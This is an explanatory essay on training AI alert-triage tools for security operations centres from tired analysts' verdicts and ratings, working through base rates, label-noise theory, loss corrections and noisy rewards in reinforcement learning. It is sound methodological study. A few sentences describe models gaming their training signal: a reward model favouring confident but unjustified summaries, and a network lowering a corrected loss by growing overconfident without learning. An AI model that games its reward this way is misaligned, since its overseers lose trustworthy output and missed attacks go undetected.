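# Feedback from overloaded security analysts as a training signal for AI

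## How analysts' feedback becomes training data

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and responds to attacks on them. Its analysts work from alerts, which are notices from detection software that something may be an attack. Analysts in a large organisation receive far more alerts than they have time to examine carefully. Software companies now sell AI tools that sort alerts, summarise them and close some automatically. Many of these tools learn from the feedback analysts give in their normal work: the classification they record for an alert, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down they give an AI-written summary, and the corrections they type when the AI gets a case wrong. Collecting this feedback takes almost no extra effort, but the analysts who give it are short of time, which raises the question of how far a model should learn from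 it.

### From an alert to a verdict

*Suspicious MS Office Child Process* is a typical detection rule from Elastic, which makes search and security-monitoring software. Every five minutes, the rule searches recent Windows records for cases where an Office program, such as Word or Excel, started one of more than fifty other programs, including the command prompt and the scripting tool PowerShell. Office programs seldom need to do this, but a document with a malicious macro (a small program embedded in the file) often makes them do it. The rule matches almost entirely on program names, so harmless and malicious macros can raise the same alert.

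Suppose Excel starts PowerShell on a laptop in the finance department. An alert joins the queue with medium severity, and an analyst performs triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert or pass it on for investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which Tier 1 analysts do triage, Tier 2 investigates what they escalate, and Tier 3 hunts for threats and does forensic work.

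The steps in Elastic's guide for this alert include tracing the chain of programs that led to PowerShell, checking for other alerts on the same user or computer in the past 48 hours, finding the document, and opening it in an isolated system to see whether it contacts outside addresses or schedules tasks. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, estimate that such work takes about an hour per alert, while Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, assumes twelve alerts an hour, or five minutes each. The classification stored in the database doesn't show how long the analyst spent.

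That classification is the verdict, and there are three classes. If an attacker sent the spreadsheet, the alert is a true positive. If Excel did start PowerShell, but only because the finance department's own reporting macro works that way, the alert is a benign positive, meaning it correctly detected activity that turned out to be harmless. Microsoft labels this class "suspicious but expected", and a common example is a penetration test, a mock attack that the organisation itself has ordered. If the reported activity never happened, the alert is a false positive. For example, a logging fault might have attributed PowerShell to Excel when the user had opened it by hand.

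Many people call any alert on harmless activity a false positive, which blurs the difference between a rule that misfires and one that correctly detects activity that turns out to be harmless. In *Revisiting the Idea of the "False Positive"*, the Cloud Security Alliance argues that the second kind of rule is working as designed, and that the weak point is the assumption that the activity usually means an attack. Training labels can also erase this difference. Khanna and colleagues train on two labels, malicious and benign, so a correct detection of harmless activity has no label of its own.

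One judgement can produce many labels. Saban (2022), in *Reduce time to response with classification*, describes a Microsoft feature that copies an incident's classification to every alert in it, and another that lets an analyst classify a list of similar alerts at once. There may therefore be far more labels than alerts that analysts actually examined. The same product shows analysts how colleagues classified similar alerts, which saves time but also makes it easy to repeat an earlier mistake.

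If the alert also comes with an AI-written summary, the analyst can leave a second record. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a tool that puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each summary. Clicking one rates the assistant's output, which is separate from giving a verdict on the alert.

### Base rate, precision and recall

Real attacks are rare among alerts, which shapes what a model can learn from analysts' verdicts. If a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a day and 10 are real attacks, the base rate, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is 0.1%. A classifier, human or machine, that flags 9 of the 10 attacks has a recall, the share of attacks it finds, of 90%. But if it also mistakenly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless alerts, that adds about 100 false alarms, so only 9 of its about 109 flags are right. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is about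 8%.

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and a share *f* of harmless alerts wrongly flagged:

precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, *f* dominates the result, and even a very good classifier raises many more false alarms than correct ones. Stefan Axelsson made this point about intrusion detection in 2000, calling it the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher repeats it and objects to accuracy (the share of all calls that are right) for the same reason. Someone who closed all 10,000 alerts unread would be 99.9% accurate and would miss every attack. Erbacher also found researchers using "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Some divide the false alarms by all harmless events, which gives 1% in the example, while others divide them by everything flagged, which gives 92%.

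By the same arithmetic, if an analyst with those error rates had labelled the day's alerts, about 100 of the 109 "attack" labels would be wrong, while the roughly 9,900 "harmless" labels would contain one mistake. That mistake would be one of the day's ten real attacks, so a model trained on the labels would lose a tenth of its examples of real attacks. It is also harder to catch than a false alarm, because escalated alerts go to a Tier 2 analyst who can correct the verdict, while closed alerts leave the queue.

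An analyst in this SOC would see about a thousand harmless alerts for each attack. Alert fatigue is the reduced attention or care that follows long exposure to many alerts, most of them false. Ndichu and colleagues attribute it to using rules written for high recall with a limited number of analysts, and they mention coping habits such as skimming the queue by severity. They measure it partly by how much an analyst's accuracy falls between the start of a shift and a later hour.

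### Four routes into a model

Supervised training is the most direct use of verdicts. Each past alert becomes an example, and the analyst's verdict becomes its label. For each alert, the model assigns a probability to every possible label. The training procedure computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded label. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce this penalty. With enough examples, the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the records. If analysts closed 95 of every 100 alerts in which Excel started PowerShell, the model will learn to assign a probability of about 95% to "close", whether or not the closures were right.

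In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a program gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Khanna and colleagues, who work at the security company CrowdStrike, have their model write out its reasoning and then a label. The reward is 1 if the response has the right format and its label matches the human one, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm samples several responses to the same alert and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Other designs use finer-grained rewards. For example, in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) train a triage model on a weighted sum, with 0.6 for coverage of threats and 0.2 each for speed and for avoiding false positives.

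Khanna and colleagues call their reward verifiable, a term from mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer independently of anyone's opinion. CrowdStrike's own summary, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, justifies the approach by saying that a triage verdict "is either right or wrong". That may be so, but the program checks whether the model agrees with an analyst, so if the analyst closed a real attack, the model earns 1 for closing it too and 0 for catching it.

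Ratings can also train the assistant indirectly. A thumbs-up covers one summary of one alert, but reinforcement learning requires scores for many new summaries that nobody has rated. Developers can therefore train a reward model, which takes an alert and a summary and predicts the rating a person would give. They then train the assistant to write summaries with higher predicted ratings. Khanna and colleagues trace the method to the first uses of reinforcement learning on language models, where the learned score stood for human preferences. If raters happen to like short, confident summaries, the reward model can learn that preference and give high scores to confident summaries even when nothing in the alert justifies the confidence.

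All of these methods produce new weights. Feedback can also reach a model through its context, the text it reads before answering, which leaves the weights unchanged. A Microsoft triage agent, for instance, turns an analyst's written correction into a "lesson" for use on similar alerts. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) uses a language model to distil past decisions to close or escalate alerts into written instructions, which a triage agent follows and the system rewrites when the organisation's standards change. An administrator can find a mistaken lesson in the memory and remove it, whereas undoing a mistaken label after training generally means training again without it. But a lesson can affect every similar alert as soon as someone saves it, so a single bad correction may matter more than a single bad label among hundreds of thousands.

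### What one click can mean

An analyst who clicks to give feedback may be judging whether the alert was an attack, whether the organisation wanted it closed, or whether the assistant's output was useful. These judgments often differ, and the record seldom shows which one the analyst had in mind.

Suppose now that the finance macro is legitimate. The organisation may still want an alert every time it runs, because a hostile macro on the same laptop would look much the same, or it may want no more of these alerts. In Saban's scheme, each option combines a statement about the alert with a wish about future ones. "True positive" means a real threat that the user wants to hear about again. "Informational, expected activity" means an accurate alert about normal behaviour, which the user can ignore now but should expect again. "False positive" means a mistaken alert that the user generally does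 not want to see again. An analyst who knows that the alert was accurate, but never wants another like it, has to choose between describing the alert correctly and telling the software what to do. Some services let analysts avoid this choice. Expel's *Understanding Investigations*, a guide for clients of the network-monitoring firm, provides a separate closing option for authorised activity that the client still wants to know about.

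Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their data reflect one company's priorities and tolerance for risk, not universal truths. Those priorities also change. Contact with a known hostile address may call for escalation one month and be safe to dismiss the next, once the firewall blocks the address. The address is as hostile as before, but the right label for the company's purposes has changed. A model that treats the way analysts closed old alerts as evidence of what is malicious would learn the wrong lesson from both months.

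Ratings are even vaguer. Google asks users to rate the agent's assessment of the threat, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show whether they did. An analyst might give a thumbs-down to a correct assessment because the explanation was two pages long, or a thumbs-up to a wrong one because it read well and let them close the alert quickly.

### Consistency and validity

Feedback is consistent if the same alert gets the same answer again, whether from another analyst or from the same one on another day, and valid if the answer is right. Khanna and colleagues separate the two by having their model answer each alert eight times and counting the alerts on which all eight answers are wrong. On those alerts the model is perfectly consistent but never valid. They don't apply this measure to people, but analysts can also be consistently wrong. If every analyst on a team closes Office alerts from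 the finance department without investigating, their verdicts will agree completely, but they will be wrong when an attacker sends finance a malicious spreadsheet.

Analysts' labels must be both consistent and valid to provide a reliable training signal. When near-identical alerts get contradictory labels, the model needs many more labels to learn any pattern. If the labels are consistent but not valid, the model easily learns a wrong pattern.

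Validity is much harder to check than consistency because it requires knowing the correct label, not just getting a second opinion. Ndichu and colleagues therefore give each alert two labels in their formal account, the true one and the one the analyst assigned. Working datasets often contain only the analyst's label, and precision and recall then measure agreement with the analyst rather than correctness. For example, Chen and colleagues require their triage agent to reach a recall of 1.0 on past alerts, which means it must escalate every alert that the company's analysts escalated. The agent is not penalized for failing to escalate an attack that the analysts closed.

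The effect of fatigue on such data depends on the pattern of analysts' mistakes as well as their number. Suppose two tired analysts each misjudge 5 alerts in 100. One wrongly closes some alerts and wrongly escalates others, across every kind of alert. The other's mistakes are nearly all closures of medium-severity Office alerts in the last hours of the night shift. An accuracy measure would show the same decline for both, but only the second analyst's records contain a habit for a model to learn. Ghifiardi and Rachman raise a related concern that past verdicts in their own data may have influenced the categories that the monitoring software assigns to alerts. They recommend checking, before any deployment, whether those categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule. For fatigued analysts in general, evidence is needed on whether their errors are scattered or lean one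 way.

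## Theory: errors that more data or a correction can remove

Learning theorists have worked out how much different kinds of labeling errors harm a model. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, a model can still learn the right rule, given more labels. If analysts miss attacks more often than they mark harmless alerts as attacks, more labels won't correct the model's threshold for calling something an attack, but a developer who knows both error rates can correct it.

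### Random errors and the need for more data

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied the simplest kind of label noise, meaning differences between recorded labels and the truth. Their example is a customs officer learning to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the officer is told the result of a search of every traveller, but some searches miss contraband, and some innocent travellers carry contraband that someone else hid in their luggage. The model assumes that each label is wrong with the same probability η (eta), regardless of the traveller's appearance or errors in other labels. Angluin and Laird require η to be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information about the truth, and above it a learner would do better by assuming the opposite of every label.

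Suppose the learner chooses from a list of candidate rules, one of which is correct. With clean labels, a single contradiction would eliminate a candidate. With noisy labels even the correct rule contradicts some of them, so Angluin and Laird pick the rule with the fewest contradictions. A rule that misclassifies a share *d* of cases contradicts a recorded label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. Its expected rate of contradiction is therefore

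*d* × (1 − η) + (1 − *d*) × η = η + *d* × (1 − 2η)

The correct rule has *d* = 0 and contradicts a share η of the labels. Every other rule contradicts more, and the excess is proportional to its error. Diochnos (2026) states in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that this kind of noise preserves the expected ordering of the candidates. It only shrinks the expected gaps between them to 1 − 2η times their original size.

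A noise level of η multiplies the gap between two rates by 1 − 2η, and the number of examples needed to tell the rates apart is proportional to one over the gap squared. Data needs therefore grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², which means about 1.6 times as many labels at 10% noise, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor, so no algorithm can avoid this growth, even on a quantum computer.

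A SOC may be able to collect enough alerts to make up for noisy labels. At a base rate of 1%, closing every alert is wrong on only 1% of them, so a useful rule has to be wrong on far fewer, say 0.1%. For 1,000 candidate rules and 95% confidence, Angluin and Laird's formula for clean labels gives ln(1,000/0.05)/0.001, or about 10,000 alerts. If noisy labels require 25 times as many, the total is 250,000, which a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day collects in under a month.

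This guarantee covers a learner that picks from a limited list of rules. A large neural network, unlike such a learner, can memorise individual wrong labels. The 2026 paper *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* reports experiments on 90 combinations of dataset, network design and noise rate. In 77 of them, there was a measurable gap between how well the network fitted the noisy labels and how well it fitted the truth. The gap was more common at higher noise rates, and in one example it kept growing throughout training. Developers who rely on the quantity of verdicts therefore also need to limit memorisation, for instance by stopping training early.

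### When analysts miss more than they flag

A single η describes analysts poorly because they can make two kinds of error. The miss rate *m* is the share of real attacks they record as harmless, and the false-flag rate *f* is the share of harmless alerts they record as attacks.

Take a group of alerts that look the same to the model, and let *p* be the true probability that an alert in the group is an attack. Analysts record "attack" for a share 1 − *m* of the attacks and a share *f* of the rest. The recorded probability of "attack", *q*, is therefore

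*q* = (1 − *m*) × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *m* − *f*) × *p* + *f*

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives the same equation. With ordinary training, a model's output approaches *q* as the number of verdicts grows, because *p* is not in the training data. As long as *m* and *f* add up to less than 1, *q* rises whenever *p* rises, so ranking alerts by *q* gives the same order as ranking them by *p*. A SOC that uses the model only to decide which alerts to read first needs more verdicts to train it, but ends up with the same queue it would get from error-free verdicts.

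The trouble starts when a tool acts on a fixed cut-off, for example by closing every alert with less than a 50% probability of being an attack. Setting *q* to 0.5 and solving for *p* shows that the model calls an attack only when

*p* > (0.5 − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

If the two rates are equal, this is still 0.5. Errors at equal rates may do little harm. Natarajan and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier on an artificial two-dimensional dataset. It was 90.8% accurate when trained on clean labels and 88.5% accurate when trained after they had flipped 40% of the labels in each class.

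When analysts miss attacks and raise false flags at different rates, the cut-off between attacks and harmless alerts moves. In an invented example, two teams, one of them overloaded, label the same 20,000 alerts, of which 200 are attacks. The overloaded team dismisses more alerts of both kinds, so it misses more attacks but raises fewer false flags.

| | Rested team | Overloaded team |
|---|---|---|
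| Miss rate *m* | 10% | 40% |
| False-flag rate *f* | 1% | 0.5% |
| Attacks recorded as harmless | 20 | 80 |
| Harmless alerts recorded as attacks | 198 | 99 |
| Share of all labels that are right | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Share of "attack" labels that are right | 48% | 55% |
| True probability above which the model calls an attack | 0.55 | 0.83 |

A model trained on the overloaded team's labels reports an attack only when the true probability of one is above 83%. A manager who compared the teams by accuracy, or by the precision of their escalations, would still prefer the overloaded team.

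Such a model can do worse than the analysts whose verdicts trained it. Suppose 70 of 100 similar alerts are attacks. The overloaded analysts catch 42 and miss 28, so about 42% of the recorded labels are "attack". Because that is below half, the model closes all 100 alerts and misses all 70 attacks. More verdicts from the same team would only make the model's 42% estimate more precise.

Few SOCs would wait for a 50% probability, since a missed attack usually does far more harm than a wasted investigation. At a lower cut-off the distortion is smaller, but it can make the effective cut-off either too high or too low. A tool set to escalate above 5% would in effect escalate above 7.6% with the overloaded team's labels and above 4.5% with the rested team's. False flags matter more at low cut-offs, because the model's output never falls below *f*. With the rested team's labels, a tool with a 1%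 cut-off would escalate every alert that had any chance of being an attack. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) later extended the analysis to measures of success other than accuracy.

### Correcting the loss

If the model's outputs are good estimates of *q*, the developer can correct the error by moving the cut-off, without changing the model. A true probability of 50% corresponds to a recorded probability of (1 − *m* + *f*)/2, which is about 30% for the overloaded team and 46% for the rested one. The developer can set the tool to flag an attack when the model's output is above that figure.

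Natarajan and colleagues also show how to make the correction during training, by changing the loss, the penalty that training reduces. For a given prediction, let *L*(attack) be the penalty if the label is "attack" and *L*(harmless) the penalty if it is "harmless". Ordinary training uses whichever one matches the recorded label. The corrected loss mixes the two. When the analyst recorded "attack", it is

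[(1 − *f*) × *L*(attack) − *m* × *L*(harmless)] / (1 − *m* − *f*)

and when the analyst recorded "harmless", it is

[(1 − *m*) × *L*(harmless) − *f* × *L*(attack)] / (1 − *m* − *f*)

The first term in each is the usual penalty for the recorded label. The subtracted term corrects for alerts elsewhere in the data that carry the wrong label. Some real attacks are recorded as harmless, which trains the model to close alerts like them, so the subtracted term makes each attack that analysts did catch offset this effect by an amount that depends on *m*. Label errors also shrink the training signal, and the divisor restores it to full size. Natarajan and colleagues find these weights by requiring the average penalty to be correct both for a real attack and for a harmless alert, which gives two equations with two unknowns.

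For the overloaded team, each alert recorded as an attack adds 1.67 × *L*(attack) − 0.67 × *L*(harmless) to the total, and each alert recorded as harmless adds 1.01 × *L*(harmless) − 0.01 × *L*(attack). Out of 100 real attacks, the team records 60 as attacks and 40 as harmless. The 40 misses add about 40 × *L*(harmless), and the 60 catches subtract the same amount. This leaves 100 × *L*(attack), exactly what clean labels would have given.

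The correction works on average, but it increases chance variation because dividing by a number below 1 magnifies sampling error. The amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − *m* − *f*)², or about 1.3 times for the rested team and 2.8 times for the overloaded one. When both rates equal η, this is the same 1/(1 − 2η)² factor as for random noise. Natarajan and colleagues prove their result for losses with an upper limit, but the logarithmic penalty common in training has none. A network can therefore make the subtracted term arbitrarily large by growing ever more certain about the recorded attacks, and so lower its total penalty without learning anything.

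A second method from the same paper uses the ordinary loss without subtraction, but gives recorded attacks more weight than recorded harmless alerts, in the ratio (1 + *m* − *f*) to (1 − *m* + *f*). For the overloaded team that is about 2.3 to 1. The developer has only one number to set, and Natarajan and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data. In a SOC, though, the held-out data would normally carry the same analysts' verdicts, so this search would tend to favour the value that best reproduces their misses.

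In tests on six small standard datasets, the corrected loss did well at moderate noise and poorly at high noise. On the heart disease dataset, accuracy was 83% with 20% of the labels flipped in each class and 57% with 40% flipped. That dataset has only 270 records, and always guessing the larger class would give 56% accuracy. At 40% noise, the theory requires 25 times as much data as with clean labels, and correcting the loss can't make up for the missing data.

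Both methods assume that the developer knows *m* and *f*, and that each rate is the same for every alert in its class. The second assumption is stronger. If analysts miss 10% of ransomware but 70% of logins with stolen passwords, a single correction for a 40% miss rate is too strong for ransomware and too weak for the logins. The guarantees above do not cover this case-dependent error, which is label noise whose rate varies with the features of the alert.

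### What it costs to measure the miss rate

Verdicts alone don't reveal *m*. The overloaded team, which misses 80 of 200 attacks, leaves the same kind of record as a team that faces about 120 attacks and misses none. Angluin and Laird found a way to estimate η from noisy labels alone, using the lowest rate at which any candidate rule contradicts the labels. But this works only if one of the candidate rules is right about every case. When a harmless finance macro and a malicious one look identical to the model, no such rule exists, and the method counts the ambiguity as analyst error.

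The team therefore needs alerts whose true class it knows. For the false-flag rate, Tier 2 already provides many of them. In the example, it would find that 99 of the overloaded team's 219 escalations were harmless. Dividing 99 by the number of harmless alerts gives *f*, provided Tier 2 is right.

Missed attacks get no second look, so *m* has to come from a deliberate check. The usual formula for estimating a proportion to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, is

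*n* = 1.96² × *m* × (1 − *m*) / *e*²

If *m* is 40% and the margin is 5 percentage points, *n* is about 370 real attacks. At a base rate of 1%, a random audit would have to cover about 37,000 alerts to find that many. The audit also has to be careful, because a hurried one would repeat the original mistakes. At an hour per alert, it would take one person around twenty years.

Planting test alerts is much cheaper. The team replays 370 recorded or simulated attacks through its detection software, adds the resulting alerts to the normal queue, and counts how many the analysts close. If analysts recognise a test, they will take more care than usual and the measured miss rate will be too low. The rate will also be wrong if the planted attacks are easier or harder to spot than real ones. Putting all 370 into one batch of 20,000 alerts would nearly triple the number of attacks in it, which might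 change how analysts behave. Planting ten a day for five or six weeks would disturb the work less.

For the overloaded team, estimating *m* to within 5 percentage points is good enough. If the developer believes *m* is 35% or 45% when it is 40%, the corrected model labels an alert an attack when the true probability exceeds 0.54 or 0.46, respectively, compared with 0.83 for the uncorrected model. Natarajan and colleagues fed their methods rates that were wrong by up to 40 percentage points, and in most cases accuracy barely changed. But their datasets were far more balanced than a SOC's, with 29% to 57% of records in the positive class. When only 1% of alerts are attacks, an error of half a percentage point in the false-flag rate equals half the base rate.

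### Reinforcement learning with wrong rewards

Since 2025, researchers have asked the same questions about reinforcement learning, mostly for language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. A checker, such as a set of software tests or another model, gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. It can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) subtract both error rates from 1 and call the result *J*. In their mathematical model, if *J* is above zero, training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, but more slowly. At zero, accuracy drifts, and below zero it falls until wrong answers dominate. They saw the same change of direction at zero when they trained a small language model to write Python.

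Studies disagree on whether noise only slows training or also does lasting harm to accuracy. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for all of its answers to a problem at once. Reversal rates up to 20% lowered performance by less than one percentage point, and 30% lowered it by about two, though with so few runs the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points. At 40%, performance fell substantially. Reversing results for individual answers did more harm, lowering performance by about four points at the best checkpoint when the rate was 10%. But *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) reports that the gap in accuracy persisted even with much more computation, and that rejecting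 right answers did more damage than accepting wrong ones. Rad and colleagues' programming experiments suggest that accepting wrong answers does more damage.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, offer an explanation for the lasting gap. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Noise weakens the reward but leaves this penalty at full strength, so training settles at a lower accuracy however long it runs. The paper adapts Natarajan and colleagues' correction to rewards. To estimate the checker's error rates, the researchers tested it on planted answers, which were the known solutions to 1,494 mathematics problems with half of them corrupted. One of their checkers rejected 39% of right answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones, a pattern close to the overloaded team's. With that checker, the correction raised a small Llama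 model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%.

An analyst's verdict stays the same every time the alert comes up in training, unlike most of these artificial errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors on each pass, so a reward that was wrong once would probably be right the next time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested fixed wrong answers and got worse results. They found that at least 16% of the answers were right in a dataset that earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong. After they removed these, training on the rest gave accuracy 8–10% lower than training on clean data. With half the answers wrong, methods that correct for noise did no better than ordinary training.

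Zhu and Kang's other experiment is closer to a SOC, because people made the mistakes while labelling. The task was to turn English questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples by hand and had to correct 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Errors like these are case-dependent because they vary with the difficulty of the question, so there is no reason to expect a correction with one error rate per class to fit them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) also found that the structure of the errors matters. Random errors merely delayed training, while rewarding any answer that contained a particular word could destroy the model's accuracy.

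Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. They also describe a low-effort way to estimate how often a checker rejects right answers, which is to send about 10% of its rejections to a second checker during training. This method suits mathematics, where one audit found that 38.5% of rejected answers were right. But only 0.4% of the closed alerts in the overloaded team's records are attacks, so rechecking a tenth of those alerts would take about 2,000 investigations and find about eight attacks.

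Triage poses another difficulty, mostly absent from these experiments, because alerts that look identical may or may not be attacks, whereas a mathematics problem has a definite answer. Under Khanna and colleagues' reward for matching the analyst's label, answering "malicious" for a group of similar alerts earns an average of *q*, the share labelled malicious, and answering "benign" earns 1 − *q*. If the overloaded team had supplied the labels, the model would earn more by answering "benign" whenever the true probability of an attack was below 0.83. This is the same shifted cut-off as in supervised training, but it is harder to undo. A supervised model outputs 42% for the group with 70 attacks in 100, and the developer can still lower the cut-off to 30%. Reinforcement learning pushes the model to give the higher-reward answer every time, which is "benign" for both a group at 42% and one at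 2%, so its answers no longer distinguish the two groups.

The correction therefore has to go into the rewards, where the standard algorithm can cancel it. GRPO, the algorithm used in most of these studies, samples several answers to the same problem, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. All the answers to one alert are scored against the same verdict, so they can earn only two different rewards, one for each label. Dividing by the spread removes any change in the gap between the two, including the extra weight that the correction gives to recorded attacks. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that GRPO cancels such simple rescaling. They also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. A triage developer could use that variant or apply the 2.3-to-1 weighting after the division.

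## Theory: errors tied to particular cases, and feedback that is never given

An error rate for a whole class, such as a 40% miss rate for attacks, averages over easy-to-spot and hard-to-spot attacks. When the rate varies between kinds of alert, more data doesn't remove the error, and a correction based on the average can leave the hardest attacks undetected. Feedback can also mislead because most outputs never get any, and people are more likely to comment on some outputs than on others.

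### Attacks that look like routine work

Some intruders use an administrator's own tools and account instead of malicious software. Suppose analysts miss 60% of these attacks because the alerts look like ones they close every day. Suppose also that the model can pick out a group of alerts that are all attacks of this kind. Analysts will have labeled only 40% of the group as attacks, so a model that copies the majority label will classify all of them as harmless.

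More verdicts make the model more likely to learn the wrong answer. With ten such alerts, there is a one-in-six chance that most labels are right and the model learns the correct answer by luck, but with a thousand, that chance is practically zero.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general formula. It is the earlier equation for the recorded probability of an attack, except that both error rates now depend on the alert's features, *x*:

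*q*(*x*) = (1 − *m*(*x*)) × *p*(*x*) + *f*(*x*) × (1 − *p*(*x*))

The overloaded team in the earlier example missed 80 of 200 attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless alerts. Suppose 100 of those attacks imitated administrative work, and the team missed 60 of them and 20 of the other 100, which were more conspicuous. The average miss rate is still 40%, and the corrected loss would use that figure for both kinds of attack.

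| | Conspicuous attacks | Attacks imitating administration |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20% | 60% |
| Share recorded as attacks when every alert is one | 80% | 40% |
| True probability above which an uncorrected model calls an attack | 0.62 | never |
| The same, after correcting for a 40% miss rate | 0.37 | 0.75 |

With the correction, the model no longer closes the group that consists entirely of attacks. But if 70% of the group were attacks and the rest were legitimate administration, the corrected model would still close all of it.

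### When the ranking survives

Menon and colleagues also worked out what a model can get right when nobody knows the error rates. Their condition for classification is that each alert has the same chance of a wrong label whether it is an attack or not, and that this chance, *e*(*x*), is below one half. Then

*q*(*x*) − 0.5 = (1 − 2*e*(*x*)) × (*p*(*x*) − 0.5)

The recorded and true probabilities therefore fall on the same side of 50%. With enough data, copying the majority label works even if the error rate is 1% for one kind of alert and 45% for another. The overloaded team doesn't meet the condition, because it misses more than half of the imitation attacks and hardly ever flags a harmless alert.

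The result also fails at any cut-off other than 50%. If a SOC wants to escalate every alert with a true probability above 5%, the matching recorded probability under Menon and colleagues' formula is 14% for alerts with a 10% error rate and 32% for alerts with a 30% error rate, so no single cut-off on the recorded probability is right for both.

A SOC that uses the model only to order its queue needs less. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking survives if errors depend only on how suspicious an alert really is, and if three further conditions hold:

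- Both error rates are highest for borderline alerts and fall towards the clear cases.
- The miss rate minus the false-flag rate does not grow as alerts become more suspicious.
- The two rates add up to less than 1 for every alert.

These conditions suit analysts who make most of their mistakes on close calls, but not imitation attacks, which analysts often miss even though the alerts are certainly attacks. In the example, a group made up entirely of imitation attacks has a recorded probability of 40%. A group of conspicuous alerts, only 60% of which are attacks, has a recorded probability of 48%, so the model puts the conspicuous alerts higher in the queue.

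Menon and colleagues tested the favourable case on handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels most often for the digits that were hardest to tell apart. With 30% of the labels wrong, an ordinary linear model was 94% accurate and the Isotron algorithm was 96% accurate. Isotron assumes only that the probability of recording one label rather than the other rises steadily with some weighted sum of the features. With 45% wrong, the linear model was 69% accurate and Isotron 81%. These flips treated both classes alike, so the experiment is weak evidence that either method would work on labels from analysts who lean towards closing alerts.

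Lowering the cut-off recovers some of the missed attacks. Any cut-off below 40% catches the group in which every alert is an attack. In a real queue, though, imitation attacks are mixed with much genuine administration, and perhaps 1% of such alerts are attacks. The recorded probability is then about 0.9%, compared with 1.3% for conspicuous alerts that are just as likely to be attacks and 0.5% for alerts that are never attacks. A cut-off of 0.8% would catch both the imitation and the conspicuous attacks, but it leaves little room for error in estimating the false-flag rate.

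### Estimating error rates from labels alone

A developer who knew the miss rate for each kind of alert could correct for it, but one verdict per alert isn't enough to work out that rate. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example that applies directly to alerts. Suppose analysts record 70% of a group of alerts as attacks. Every alert may have been an attack, and the analysts missed 30%. Or 70% may have been attacks, and the analysts missed 10% of those and flagged 23% of the harmless alerts. Both explanations predict the same records, however many alerts the group contains.

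Liu and colleagues prove that three independent labels per alert are enough to determine the analysts' error rates, but two are not. The developer has three unknowns for each group: the true share of attacks, the miss rate and the false-flag rate. With two labels, an alert can be marked "attack" zero, one or two times. The shares of these outcomes add up to 1, so they provide only two independent numbers. A third label adds a fourth possible outcome, which provides the third number.

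Suppose half the alerts in a group are attacks, and analysts miss 60% of them. If each alert gets one verdict, about 20% will be labeled attacks, the same share that perfect analysts would report if a fifth of the alerts were attacks. If each alert gets three verdicts, perfect analysts would always agree, but these analysts would disagree on about 37% of the alerts.

The theorem applies only when the group contains both attacks and harmless alerts. If every alert is an attack and analysts miss 60% of them, the verdicts look like tosses of a coin that lands on "attack" 40% of the time. They would look the same if every alert were harmless and analysts flagged 40% of them. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence that analysts don't flag that many harmless alerts.

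The labels must also be independent given the true class, which is hard to arrange in a SOC. Analysts on one team share training and written procedures, and the Microsoft feature described earlier shows them how colleagues classified similar alerts. If all three reviewers close anything that looks like administrative activity, three verdicts on such an alert contain no more information than one.

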